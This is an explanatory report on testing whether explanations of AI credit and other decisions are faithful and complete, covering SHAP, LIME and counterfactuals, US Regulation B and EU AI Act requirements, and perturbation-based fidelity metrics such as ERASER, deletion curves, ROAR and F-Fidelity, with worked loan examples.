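# Testing whether explanations of AI decisions are accurate and complete: fidelity benchmarks and coverage audits

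## What an explainability control is and what it means for one to work

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use AI models to help decide who gets a loan, a policy, a job interview or a benefit. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to see directly why they produced a particular output. An explainability control is a procedure or technical measure meant to ensure that an AI system's outputs come with adequate reasons. It may be software that computes which inputs mattered, or an office rule that every refusal must include a statement of reasons. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes explainability controls. A fidelity test checks whether the explanations match what the model does. "Coverage audit" has no standard definition, but here it means identifying every case that requires an explanation, then measuring the share for which the organisation produced,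 recorded and delivered one.

Suppose someone applies to a US lender for a personal loan. The lender's model uses forty facts about the application to estimate a 30 percent chance of default. The lender refuses anyone above 20 percent, so it refuses this applicant. A second program, the explanation method, calculates how much each fact contributed to the estimate, picks the four that raised it most and turns each into a stock phrase such as "length of credit history". The four phrases go into an adverse action notice, the statement of principal reasons that US lenders must give when they refuse credit or worsen its terms.

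There are four separate questions about that notice. The first is whether the lender produced an explanation at all, since the job that prints the letters may have skipped every application that came through a broker. The second is whether the explanation matches the model, so that those four facts really are the ones that raised the estimate. The third is whether the applicant can understand the explanation, and the fourth is whether the applicant can act on it. An explanation can easily meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, "length of credit history" may be true and clear, but the applicant can do nothing about it except wait.

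Coverage audits check whether an explanation exists, and fidelity tests check whether it matches the model. This report covers those two questions and leaves whether readers understand an explanation and can use it to studies with people. The word "explainability" can refer to how a model works or to whether people understand its outcomes. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, found no commonly agreed definition of it. US regulatory agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD defines it as enabling the people affected to understand how an outcome came about, which depends on the reader, so a control can satisfy either definition and fail the other.

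### What the explanation methods produce

Some models need no separate explanation method. With a small decision tree, for example, a reader can follow the branches from the top to find the rule that led to a loan being refused. For other models, developers use methods that analyse the model after it has given its answer.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the refused application, each with a few values slightly altered, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to reproduce the model's outputs as closely as it can, counting the copies most similar to the real application most heavily. The result is a short list of features with their weights, which might include +0.11 for high card balances and −0.04 for steady employment. This kind of explanation, which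 gives each input feature a number for its influence on one output, is called a feature attribution. LIME's weights come from the simple formula, so they describe the model only to the extent that the formula matches it on applications similar to the real one.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also outputs a feature attribution, but it uses a method from game theory, devised by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, for dividing a sum that several players earn together. The players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount the total rises when that player joins, averaged over every possible order. In SHAP the players are the features and the total is the prediction. Take a model with only two features, debts and credit history, whose average estimate of default across all applicants is 10 percent. For the refused applicant, knowing only the debts raises the estimate to 18 percent,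 knowing only the history raises it to 14, and knowing both raises it to 30. Debts therefore add 8 points if they come first and 16 if they come second, an average of 12. History adds 4 or 12, an average of 8. The two shares sum to the 20 points that separate this applicant from the average, as exact SHAP values always do. With forty features there are too many orders to try them all, so the software uses approximations, or shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model. It must also substitute something for the features that have not yet joined, and that choice affects the results.

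Gradient saliency maps come from image recognition. For each pixel, a program computes how fast the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then shows the results as a heat map over the image. A doctor looking at a chest scan would see bright patches where the score is most sensitive. The method needs access to the model's internals and a score that changes smoothly. Many credit models are large collections of decision trees whose scores change in steps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere and the map would be blank.

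A rationale names a set of features or words as the important ones, without numbers. In a text, it might be a few highlighted phrases. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the most common way to select a rationale from a feature attribution, which is to keep the few features with the highest values. The four reasons in the refused applicant's notice are a rationale. Because the notice reduces forty numbers to four phrases, the applicant cannot tell whether the fourth reason weighed nearly as much as the first or hardly at all.

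A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input, as close as possible to the original, for which the model would have made a different decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. Anyone with access to the model can check that claim by running the altered application. But a refusal usually has many counterfactuals, such as a smaller loan or a longer job history, and the one given to the applicant may not involve the factor that most influenced the decision.

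Finally, an organisation can ask a language model for reasons. Sometimes the language model makes the decision itself, for instance by sorting job applications, and then writes a paragraph on why it rejected one. In other systems, a scoring model decides and the language model only turns a feature attribution into prose. Either way, the text is fluent but may not describe the computation behind the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the written reasoning of newer reasoning models may resemble a person's without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion.

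### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Most papers call it faithfulness, and the two words mean the same thing here. Shanklin and colleagues define it for a particular input. That definition suits the refused loan, because an explanation may correctly describe how the model generally behaves and still be wrong about this applicant. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

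Suppose the lender's model refused the applicant mainly because of the age of the applicant's car, a variable that happened to predict default in the training data. A language model drafts the notice and writes "high debt relative to income" because letters of this kind often contain that phrase. The applicant does have debts, so the loan officer who reviews the letter finds nothing odd in it. If someone lowered the debt figure in the stored application and ran the model again, the score would hardly change. The applicant spends a year paying down the debts, applies again with the same car and is refused again.

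The true reason, "age of automobile", would puzzle most applicants, and a reviewer might strike it out as a mistake. Asking staff or customers to rate explanations is therefore a poor test of fidelity. They can compare an explanation with their own idea of how lending works, but they can't see the model, so in a case like this they will rate the false reason above the true one.

The harm an unfaithful explanation does depends on how it is used. Shanklin and colleagues mention a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who uses one to find which irrelevant feature caused an error. An unfaithful explanation leads the clinician to rely on the wrong grounds and the developer to fix the wrong thing. In both cases, an unfaithful explanation does more damage when it is more plausible, because the reader has less reason to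 doubt it.

### The duty to give accurate reasons for refusing credit

In US lending, the law settles which of the two properties counts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the 1974 statute against discrimination in credit. A lender generally has 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the notice must contain either the specific reasons or a statement that the applicant may ask for them within 60 days. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out any principal reason, and must disclose the actual reason even if its link to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. The commentary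 gives the age of a car as an example.

The lender also may not simply pick the closest phrase on a standard form. Under the regulation's Appendix C, in the copy at CustomsMobile, a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

The commentary gives lenders more freedom in choosing among the factors. It sets no number of reasons, though it says more than four are unlikely to help, and it allows more than one way of selecting them. The lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. These methods can give different results. Suppose the applicant has 20 points for length of credit history and 15 for card balances. Applicants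 who just passed average 35 and 34, so card balances show the larger shortfall, 19 points against 15. All applicants together average 45 and 37, so credit history shows the larger shortfall, 25 against 22. Both rankings are acceptable, so if the notice stops at four reasons, the choice of comparison group can determine whether a factor appears on it. Both methods also require a scorecard with separate points for each factor. A machine-learning model in which the features interact has no such points, which is one reason lenders use SHAP and related methods, and why a study of credit explanation tools has tested how well they work.

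Many lenders combine a scoring model with fixed rules and human judgement. According to the CFPB commentary, the reasons a lender gives for a refusal must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If a past bankruptcy triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name the bankruptcy. If the score is borderline and a loan officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. A SHAP explanation of the score could therefore be entirely faithful to the model and still be the wrong explanation of the refusal. A lender may also have to disclose the key factors behind a credit score under a different statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but listing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the lender's own decision.

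The regulation sets much lower requirements for understanding and usefulness. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can state "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

The bureau once had guidance on how this applies to AI. Circular 2022-03 covered adverse action notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn together, and a National Consumer Law Center summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), attributes the withdrawal to a general policy against issuing guidance. The bureau did not question the documents' content in its withdrawal notice. Because the circulars interpreted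 a duty that the regulation itself imposes, withdrawing them left that duty in place.

In its 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the CFPB states that the amendment brings no new or revised disclosure requirements. The rule changes the provisions on disparate impact (liability for neutral policies with unequal effects), on discouraging applicants and on special purpose credit programs. It took effect on 21 July 2026, and NCLC reports a pending lawsuit that seeks to vacate it. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, a second rule, of May 2026, removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report on small-business credit. The page still lists notification of adverse action among the regulation's topics.

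### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, addresses explainability in two articles. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, and Annex III lists the stand-alone ones, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires providers (the firms that develop a system) to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover, where applicable, the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. "Where applicable" weakens this requirement considerably, because a provider whose system has no such capacity has little to describe.

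Article 86 gives a person affected by a deployer's decision the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the Annex III uses except critical infrastructure. The wording puts more weight on the reader's understanding and has no equivalent of Regulation B's "accurately describe". But an account that names the wrong elements can hardly explain the main elements of the decision, so a deployer needs fidelity here too.

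The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed some of the EU AI Act's dates. The general application date is still August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The legal text on EUR-Lex postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

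Article 86 lies outside Chapter III, and the amendment does not list it among the provisions with a new date, so its original start date of 2 August 2026, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, appears to still hold. It is doubtful whether a refused applicant could use the right today, because it covers only high-risk systems and the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Under the revised Article 111 on EUR-Lex, the whole Regulation applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, that also puts a private bank's unchanged credit model outside Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, also notes.

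### What a standard and a supervisors' paper make of the methods

Neither the US nor the EU text specifies which explanation method an organisation should use. ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, a technical specification from September 2025, is meant to help with that choice. According to its abstract, it describes methods for achieving the explainability objectives of different stakeholders, including academia, industry, policy makers and end users, and which methods suit which objectives across a system's life cycle (ISO, 2025). A developer looking for a bug and a refused applicant want different things from an explanation, and a lender that starts from the objective is less likely to buy one tool and use it for both. However, a suitable method can still explain a particular decision incorrectly.

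Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more sceptical. The first limitation they list for existing techniques is inaccuracy, meaning that an explanation may not faithfully represent the model's decision. Explanations can also be unstable, so that two applicants with nearly identical files receive quite different reasons, and they may not hold for a wider population. Misleading explanations can look plausible. There are no universally accepted metrics for whether an explanation is correct or complete, which makes the other defects hard to detect. They treat explainability as a matter of degree, where a supervisor's answer may be "yes, to a certain extent".

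For complex models, they propose using several methods together, since one alone may not be informative enough. This makes sense for a supervisor or a bank's own model reviewers, who can compare SHAP values with counterfactuals and ask why they differ. It helps less with the adverse action notice, because the lender has to send one list of reasons, and if two methods disagree about what belongs on it, someone must decide which to trust.

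The paper also proposes that authorities could allow complex models that fall somewhat short of the explainability standard, provided the models clearly outperform simpler ones and the bank adds safeguards such as frequent stability tests and human oversight. To limit this waiver to models that fall only somewhat short, a supervisor would need to measure the shortfall.

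## Perturbation tests: changing the input to see whether the explanation holds

A perturbation test measures how far an explanation falls short by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the result with what the explanation implies. For example, if a lender's notice names card balances as the main reason for a refusal, changing the balances in the stored application should change the estimated risk of default substantially, while changing a feature that the notice omits should change it less.

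The tester must be able to run the model, but usually doesn't need to see inside it or decide which features ought to matter. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) wanted tests for image classifiers that left out human judgement. Their concern was that a model may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, while a person marking the important region would draw a box around only the car.

### The procedure

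The tester first chooses a score to track as the input changes. For the refused applicant, it can be the estimated probability of default. For a model that sorts cases into classes, Shanklin and colleagues use the probability of the class the model originally chose, even if the altered input would lead the model to choose another. They also define the score so that higher values support the decision. A credit score on which high is good would need its sign reversed to test a refusal. Some of the tests below began with image classifiers, and *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extended two of them to models that output a quantity, such as an expected loss.

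The tester then chooses reference values. A model with forty inputs needs forty numbers, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value with another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common choices: zero, the population average, a value from another case in the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. These choices can differ greatly in a loan file. For example, setting every feature to zero gives the applicant about the best possible value for debt and about the worst for income.

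A tester can also remove a feature in more than one way. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing it with one fixed value, averaging the model's output over many replacements drawn from a reference population, and averaging only over replacements that fit the remaining features. Suppose the applicant is 22 and the tester removes the length of their credit history. Drawing replacements from all applicants will sometimes produce a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit. Drawing only from histories that a 22-year-old could have avoids this, but the tester then has to estimate how all the features vary together, which is hard with forty features. The two kinds of average agree in general only if the features are independent, and in credit data they rarely are.

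Once the reference values are fixed, the tester removes some features, or everything except them, and records the new score. If the explanation is a feature attribution, which assigns amounts to features, the tester can check whether the score changed by the amount assigned to the removed features. If it is a rationale, which only identifies the important features, the tester can check whether the score fell when those features were removed, or stayed about the same when only they were kept.

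Suppose a lender's risk score is 3a + 2b + 2bc, where a stands for missed payments, b for card balances and c for a short credit history. The last term makes high balances count for more when the history is short. The features are scaled so that the refused applicant has 1 on all three and each reference value is 0. The applicant's score is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.

### Checking the numbers in a feature attribution

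There are at least two sensible attributions for this applicant. Occlusion removes each feature on its own and records the drop in the score. The score is 4 without a, 3 without b and 5 without c, so the drops are 3, 4 and 2. SHAP averages what each feature adds over the orders in which the features could join. Feature a always adds 3. Feature b adds 2 if it joins before c and 4 if it joins after, an average of 3. Feature c adds nothing if it joins before b and 2 if it joins after, an average of 1. SHAP therefore gives 3, 3 and 1.

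The quickest check is whether the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the score at the reference values. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes this completeness check in its catalogue of explanation metrics. SHAP passes, because 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. Occlusion fails because it counts the shared term 2bc for both b and c, which gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The check is weak, because attributions of 0, 0 and 7 would also pass, although c has the smallest influence of the three.

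Infidelity is a more demanding test. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average squared gap between the change in score that the attribution predicts and the change that occurs:

infidelity = average over I of ( Σ φⱼIⱼ − (s(x) − s(x − I)) )²

Here x is the input, s is the score, φⱼ is the attribution for feature j, and Iⱼ is how much the tester lowers that feature. A lower result is better, and zero means that the attribution predicted every change in the score exactly.

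Which explanation scores better depends on which changes the tester makes. If the tester removes one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of zero, since its numbers are the resulting drops. SHAP predicts the drop for a correctly but is 1 too low for both b and c, so its infidelity is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. If the tester removes all three features at once, SHAP correctly predicts a drop of 7 and scores zero, while occlusion predicts 9 and scores 4.

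Yeh and colleagues proved that, in general, the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on how the inputs are perturbed. For single-feature removals, it is occlusion. For very small changes to one feature at a time, it is the gradient that saliency maps use. For random groups of features, weighted in a particular way, it is the Shapley values that SHAP estimates. A low infidelity score therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how it perturbed the inputs.

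The formula also multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so the attribution must be an effect per unit of the feature, but SHAP gives a total effect. If SHAP assigns 12 percentage points to debts of £20,000, the formula would predict a change of 240,000 points when the tester sets those debts to zero. The tester must first divide the attribution by the size of the change, or count each removed feature as a change of 1. The example above avoids the problem only because every feature goes from 1 to 0. Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing per-unit and total-effect attributions directly.

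Faithfulness correlation relaxes the requirement that the sizes match. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, take many groups of features of the same size, n. For each group S they add up the attributions and record how far the score falls when the whole group goes to its reference values. The result is the correlation between the two:

faithfulness correlation = corr( Σ φⱼ for j in S, s(x) − s(x with S at reference) )

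A value of 1 means that the groups with larger attributions produced proportionately larger drops. An attribution that overstated every influence tenfold would still get a 1, but it would score much worse on infidelity. Ignoring scale in this way is acceptable for an adverse action notice, which only needs the right factors at the top, but less acceptable for a bank's model reviewer who wants to know how many points the card balances took off the score.

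The size of the group also affects the correlation. With groups of one, occlusion has a correlation of 1 and SHAP has 0.87. With groups of two, the drops are 7 for a and b, 5 for a and c, and 4 for b and c. SHAP's correlation rises to 0.94 and occlusion's falls to 0.65. With more features, there are too many groups to try them all (forty features have 658,008 groups of five), so Bhatt and colleagues draw a random sample and warn that sampling may make the estimate inaccurate.

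### Checking which features the explanation names

An adverse action notice leaves out the numbers, so a test of the notice itself can only use the features it names. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced two measures for this situation. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. DeYoung and colleagues compared the models' rationales with the human ones, but they regarded agreement as a measure of plausibility only. For faithfulness they used these formulas, where R is the set of features that the rationale names:

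comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score falls when the named features are removed. A large fall suggests that the model depended on them, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when everything else is removed. Lower is better here, because a small fall suggests that the named features were nearly enough by themselves. The name is confusing, since a highly sufficient rationale has a low sufficiency score.

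Now suppose the lender can give the applicant only one reason. If it names b, removing b leaves 3a, which is 3, so comprehensiveness is 7 − 3 = 4. Keeping only b leaves 2b, which is 2, so sufficiency is 7 − 2 = 5. If the lender names a instead, removing a leaves 2b + 2bc, which is 4, so comprehensiveness is 7 − 4 = 3. Keeping only a leaves 3a, which is 3, so sufficiency is 7 − 3 = 4.

Card balances therefore have the better comprehensiveness, 4 against 3, and missed payments have the better sufficiency, 4 against 5, where lower is better. The two tests rank the explanations in opposite order. Both are calculated correctly, but the term 2bc vanishes when either b or c is missing, so b matters more when c is present. SHAP gives a and b 3 points each, so it doesn't settle which explanation is better. DeYoung and colleagues said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question and that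 their metrics were not necessarily the best.

Both measures also depend on how many features the rationale names. If an explanation ranks every word in a document, the tester has to decide where to cut off the list. DeYoung and colleagues deal with this by averaging the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words.

Deletion and insertion curves go through the whole ranking. In the version by Petsiuk and colleagues, the tester removes the pixels of an image from most to least important and plots the model's probability for the original class against the fraction removed. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. In one of their examples, according to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, removing about 4 percent of the pixels was enough to change the model's classification. Insertion goes the other way. The tester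 starts from a reference image and restores the real pixels in the same order, so that a good ranking brings the probability up early and gives a large area. With xₖ as the input after k steps, both areas are in essence averages:

area = average over k of s(xₖ)

The remaining two measures come from OpenXAI, a framework for evaluating explanations that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2022. They add random noise to features instead of removing them. As Shanklin and colleagues set out, the prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average change in the score, ignoring its direction, when the noise goes on the k highest-ranked features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same average when the noise goes on all the others:

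PGI = average of |s(x) − s(x + noise on the top k)|

PGU = average of |s(x) − s(x + noise on the rest)|

PGI should be high and PGU low. OpenXAI reports each as the area under the curve across different values of k. Both measures ignore the direction of the change in the prediction, so a feature counts as important even if adding noise to it makes the applicant look worse. This is a drawback for a notice, which is supposed to list what counted against the applicant.

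The table gives the results for our applicant. We removed or restored the features in the order a, b, c for the "a first" curves and b, a, c for the "b first" curves. The PGI and PGU figures are for k = 1, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Test | Better result | a first | b first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Higher | 3 | 4 |
| Sufficiency | Lower | 4 | 5 |
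| Area under deletion curve | Lower | 2.50 | 2.17 |
| Area under insertion curve | Higher | 3.83 | 3.50 |
| PGI | Higher | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| PGU | Lower | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Four of the tests favour b and two favour a. PGU and sufficiency disagree even though both leave the named feature alone and change the rest. Removing b and c together removes their shared term only once, so the loss is 4. A little noise leaves the shared term in place, so the score changes by 4 per unit of b and 2 per unit of c, which makes b and c look more influential than removing them both does. The purpose of the explanation determines which result should count.

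### Inputs the model has never seen

All the figures in the table assume that the formula still works when a feature is missing, which is true of a formula on paper. But a trained model learns from real cases, and its training doesn't determine how it should handle impossible ones. If a tester sets an applicant's income to zero but leaves "employed full time" and a monthly salary payment in place, the training data probably contained no such file. The model's estimate may jump because it has lost important information or only because the file is strange, and the test records a drop either way.

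Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, showed that the effect can be large. They tested a ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. It was right 73.2 percent of the time on intact photographs, 56.7 percent with 5 percent of the pixels blacked out, and 41.8 percent with 10 percent blacked out. A person would still recognise a picture missing one pixel in ten. An explanation that pointed to random pixels could therefore produce a large drop in accuracy. Zheng and colleagues report that the ordinary removal test sometimes scored completely random explanations higher than ones that agreed with the known answer.

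Removal can also add information by accident. Petsiuk and colleagues describe an insertion test that restores pixels onto a plain background. If the first region to appear is oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges to cause such errors. For deletion, they use a constant colour instead, because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

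Deletion seems less affected by strange inputs than insertion. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, prefer deletion because it starts from the real image and tests the model close to it, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image (all black in their tests). They also found that explanations that spread importance widely score better on insertion, while sharper ones score better on deletion. This would help explain why their method did best on deletion and RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, did best on insertion.

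In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how far the model's internal representation of each altered image lay from that of the nearest training image. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from images that were far from the training images by this measure, while 80 percent of the deletion score came from images that were still reasonably close. A high insertion score may therefore mainly reflect how quickly an explanation restores something the model recognises.

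### How the reference value changes the ranking of methods

People often use these tests to choose between explanation methods, so it matters whether the best-scoring method depends on the reference value. Picard and colleagues tested this on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They calculated deletion scores repeatedly for more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 images, changing only what replaced the deleted pixels. Across deletion and insertion, they used 11 reference values and 14,000 explanations. Some reference values were a single colour, such as black or the dataset's average colour. Others were random noise, pixels shuffled within the image, or a scrambled version of the image's frequencies.

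The deletion ranking changed markedly with the reference value, even though the model, the images and the explanations stayed the same. The same happened with a second type of model, a Vision Transformer, on 6,000 explanations and nine reference values. Picard and colleagues point out that someone could choose the reference value to favour a particular method. A lender comparing explanation tools should therefore choose the reference value before seeing any results, and should be wary of a vendor's ranking based on only one value.

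The insertion ranking was much more stable on the ResNet50 and a little less so on the transformer. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion starts from an image that is unfamiliar to the model whatever the reference value, and the best-scoring methods are those that make the image familiar in the fewest steps. The ranking could be stable because it consistently measures this irrelevant property.

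They also showed that the problem arises even in simple models. Take a score of 2u + v for an applicant with u = 1 and v = 10. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, removing v lowers the score by 10 and removing u lowers it by 2, so the best explanation ranks v first. If the test instead adds the same amount of random noise to each feature, u has twice the effect of v, because only the weights matter. Picard and colleagues proved the general result for linear models. With a zero reference value, the best explanation ranks features by weight times value, as methods such as occlusion and RISE do. With added noise, it ranks them by weight alone, which suits gradient saliency. As expected, RISE does well when the reference value is black, since it computes its explanations by darkening parts of the image.

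Combining the insertion and deletion tests doesn't stop the ranking of explanation methods from depending on the reference value. Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score and found the result more consistent. Picard and colleagues later tried this with 12 methods and 10 reference values, some of which removed more information than those in the earlier work, and the ranking still changed.

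A better reference value would help, but none of the 11 that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information in a region and left an image similar to those the model was trained on. The values that removed the most information also produced the least similar images. Some values also added information of their own, since the model often confidently predicted a class for an image made up entirely of the reference value.

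Using a generative model to fill the gap with something realistic can make a correct explanation fail the test. Picard and colleagues explain why with the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation highlights the snow. When the tester deletes the snow, the generative model puts it back because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter scene, and the classifier's score hardly changes. Something similar could happen in a loan file if the tester replaced the applicant's income with a likely value given their job, rent and bank deposits. The replacement would be close to the true income, so income would seem not to matter.

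Picard and colleagues propose generating a reference image for each model that brings the activity in the layer just before the output as close to zero as possible. For that model, the image contains almost no evidence for any class. It removed information more efficiently than existing reference values while staying closer to the training data. But the search for this image must be repeated for every model and, as they acknowledge, may not find the best one. They also judged the image by the two properties they had designed it to have, so their results show that it is a more sensible replacement for a pixel, but not that the resulting ranking of explanation methods is correct.

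### Retraining the model on the altered inputs

Another approach is to train a new model on the altered inputs, so that they no longer differ from its training data. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The tester generates explanations for the whole training set, removes the features that they rank highest, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. Since the new model was trained on altered images, poor accuracy probably means that the removed features contained information it needed.

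Zheng and colleagues report that in 2022 Rong and colleagues found a serious flaw in ROAR, called information leakage. The pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the answer. Suppose an explanation method accurately outlines the bird in every photograph of a bird. Removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the retrained model can learn to recognise. Its accuracy then stays high, as if the pixels didn't matter, so the good explanation gets a low ROAR score.

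ROAR is also slow, because every explanation method requires its own retrained model. And it measures how much accuracy a new model loses without a feature, which can differ from how much the original model relied on that feature. If income and monthly bank deposits contain nearly the same information, a new model trained without income will learn to use the deposits and lose little accuracy. The original model may still have relied heavily on income when it refused the applicant, and the lender has to explain that model's decision.

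### Fine-tuning with random masks

F-Fidelity, the method of Zheng and colleagues, avoids the leakage by keeping the explanations out of the training. The tester copies the model and trains the copy a little further on inputs with randomly chosen elements removed, up to 10 percent of the total by default. An element may be a pixel, a word or a moment in a series of sensor readings. The copy learns to handle inputs with missing elements, and the random removals give it no information about the right answer. The same copy can be used to test every explanation method.

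The test stays within the limits of that training. The tester removes a random half of the elements that an explanation ranks highest, but never more than 10 percent of the whole input, then repeats this 50 times per input and calculates how far the copy's accuracy falls. For a second measure, the tester does the same with the lowest-ranked elements, and accuracy should fall only slightly if the explanation is good.

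To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues needed explanations whose correct ranking they already knew. They took explanations from an established method and added random noise in several steps, in most experiments from none to complete replacement. An accurate test should rank these versions from least to most noisy. They compared four tests: ordinary removal, ROAR, F-Fidelity, and R-Fidelity, an earlier method of theirs that removes a random part of the explanation but doesn't fine-tune the model.

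The next table shows the results for a ResNet when the tests removed the most important pixels. Each figure is the rank correlation between the amount of noise and the fall in accuracy. More noise should lead to a smaller fall, so −1 is perfect and +1 means the test ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. SmoothGrad Squared, GradCAM and LayerCAM produce heat maps, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

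| Images and explanation method | Ordinary removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

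For GradCAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary removal and ROAR ranked the explanations in nearly reverse order, so an organisation relying on either would have preferred the noisier ones. One possible reason is that GradCAM highlights compact regions, while noise scatters the removed pixels across the picture, which may confuse the model more than removing a single patch does. F-Fidelity got the direction right in every row, but −0.60 is far from perfect and the −0.26 for LayerCAM is weak. Zheng and colleagues call the LayerCAM result superior performance, which is true only compared with the other three.

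All four tests did much better on these same images when they removed the least important pixels, correlating perfectly with the correct order. They did worse on sensor data from a boiler, even when removing the least important inputs. There, the correlation with the correct order (here +1 is perfect) was 0.22 for ordinary removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

On text, the extra work brought little benefit. Zheng and colleagues repeated the noise experiment on film reviews and yes-or-no questions, leaving out ROAR, and ordinary removal was perfect or nearly so because the language models were less sensitive to missing words. With a tenth of the words missing, one model's accuracy on the film reviews fell from 82.5 to 79.8 percent, compared with the fall of more than 30 points for the image classifier. Any organisation could therefore start with a quick check,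 masking a random 5 or 10 percent of the input and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. If it loses little, Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler tests.

F-Fidelity is also faster than ROAR. Comparing two explanation methods on Tiny-ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR, and the gap grows with each additional method because F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model only once.

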